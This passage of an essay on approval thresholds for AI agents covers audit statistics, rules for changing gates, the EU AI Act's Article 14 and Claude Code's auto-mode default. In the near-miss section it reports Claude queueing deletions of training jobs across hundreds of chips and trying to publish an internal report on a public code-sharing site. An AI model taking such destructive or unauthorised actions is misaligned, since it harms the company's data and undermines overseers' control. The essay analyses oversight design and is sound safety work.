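Deletions without a backup are too dangerous to release at random, so a second reviewer could instead judge some of the refused requests without knowing the first reviewer's answer. The company can also look at what people did after a refusal. If engineers regularly run a refused command by hand and nothing goes wrong, the gate is probably too strict for that command.

### Why audits cannot rule out a disaster

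The rule of three works badly for very rare, very large harms. The threshold for deleting data without a backup was 0.006%. The company would need 50,000 clean audits to show that the harm rate is below that. If the agent makes 100 such deletions a month, collecting that many audits would take almost 42 years.

Even if a shorter audit were clean, the company could not tell whether it was safe to let the agent continue. Suppose one kind of action could cost the company $10 million. After 3,000 clean audits, the chance of that loss could still be as high as 0.1% per action, for an expected loss of up to $10,000 each time.

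The rule also assumes that actions are independent and that the proportion of harmful ones stays constant. Disasters often violate these assumptions. A flaw in an update, or an attacker who finds a way past the gate, can produce thousands of harmful actions in an afternoon after years without any.

Near misses are more informative than a clean record. Anthropic describes a long session in which Claude tried to stop programs across roughly 2,000 pods (small groups of programs that run together) and had queued deletions that would have destroyed training jobs on hundreds of chips. Auto mode flagged the commands before they ran. In another case, Claude could not upload a report to an internal drive and tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site instead. Anthropic does not say how many sessions these cases came from, so they can't be used to estimate how often this happens, but they show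 that an agent can propose such actions in ordinary work.

For harms of this size, the company should limit what the agent can do. It might prevent the agent from deleting more than a few records at a time, or require a second engineer for larger deletions. Such a limit caps the damage no matter how wrong the risk estimate is.

### Rules for changing a threshold

The company should decide what evidence it will accept before it collects any. Suppose it lets a supplier's patches skip review after 600 good ones in a row, and restarts the count whenever a bad patch appears. A supplier whose patches are bad 0.5% of the time has about a 5% chance of passing with its first 600 patches. But if it sends 300 patches a month, the restarts raise its chance of passing within a year to about 60%. The company needs to set the number of patches and the date of the decision in advance.

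It also needs to consider the risk of turning away a good supplier. A supplier with only 0.1% bad patches still has a 45% chance of failing the 600-patch test. Checking 950 patches and allowing one bad patch gives the same protection against a poor supplier and lets this good one pass 75% of the time, but it takes about five weeks longer. Drug trials face the same trade-off between error rates and delay on a larger scale.

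The plan should also say what would reverse the decision. The company might resume reviews if three or more of the next 600 patches are bad. This would happen about 2% of the time if the true rate is still 0.1%, and 94% of the time if it has risen to 1%. Without such a rule, the company may resume reviews after a single bad patch because it embarrassed a senior manager.

Each threshold needs a named owner who answers for both kinds of harm. A reviewer who gets blamed for every accident is a poor choice, and so is a manager whose project is waiting for the agent. Every month the owner should see the list of accidents alongside how long good actions waited and what harm the wait probably caused. A figure such as "3,000 hours of exposure to known flaws" makes the people harmed by delay somewhat more visible.

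An accident can justify tightening a gate immediately, before anyone has gathered evidence. But the tighter threshold should expire, perhaps after 30 days, unless an audit shows that the risk has risen. Otherwise each accident leaves the gate a little stricter. A looser threshold should expire too, because agents, suppliers and attackers change.

Any proposal to tighten a gate should also include its effect on the queue, since a few extra cases can greatly lengthen the wait when reviewers are already busy. If a new rule would push reviewers past their maximum load, the owner has to find more reviewers or raise the threshold for less dangerous cases.

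Besanson's design is a convenient place to record all this. Each rule is recorded with its source, how and when a program checks it, what happens if an action breaks it, and its operating point, which for a gate would include the threshold. The designer must also declare how much worse one kind of error is than the other. An auditor can then look up any logged action and see which rules applied and what the system did. The same record could easily include an owner and an expiry date. Besanson accepts that a good record does not make the rules right, since a system can follow a bad rule perfectly.

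### What European law requires

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires companies to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. The oversight must suit the system's risks, autonomy and setting. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, spot malfunctions, interpret its output, override it and stop it. The system must also help them stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine too readily.

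The article sets no threshold and does not generally require a person to approve each action. The main exception is for certain systems that identify people by their faces or other physical traits. Two people must normally confirm a match from one of these systems before anyone acts on it.

The Act was originally going to apply these duties to most high-risk systems from 2 August 2026. In 2026 EU lawmakers agreed to postpone them until 2 December 2027 for the uses that the Act lists as high-risk, such as recruitment and credit scoring. For AI built into products already covered by EU safety laws, the new date is 2 August 2028. The maintenance agent would probably not count as high-risk unless it helped keep critical infrastructure safe, but an agent that screened job applicants would.

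Besanson argues that companies should turn duties like those in Article 14 into checks that run inside the system. A program can check that a person answered a prompt, but it can't tell from the answer alone whether the oversight was effective. A reviewer who approves 86% of dangerous commands provides hardly any oversight. Results from seeded tests would be much better evidence of compliance than a log of approvals.

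### The new default in Claude Code

By these standards, Anthropic's decision to make auto mode the default in August 2026 was reasonable, but the safeguards were incomplete. Anthropic tested people and the classifier on the same dangerous commands, brought in outside testers, and kept manual approval as a fallback. It began with individual and Team plans, let users choose another mode, and gave Enterprise administrators time to review the change. It also stopped charging for the classifier on those first plans, which removed one reason to switch it off. Since the classifier caught far more of the dangerous commands than the people did, most users are probably safer. But the announcement gives no standard that Anthropic had set before the tests, no result that would reverse the decision, and no date for reviewing it. Its figures from real sessions don't show how often serious harm occurs in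 each mode, and none of its tests could rule out a rare disaster. The change may also miss many of the least protected users, because anyone who had already chosen a default got at most a one-time suggestion to switch. In late October Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default in most of its other Claude apps, although the safety data it had published covered only Claude Code.
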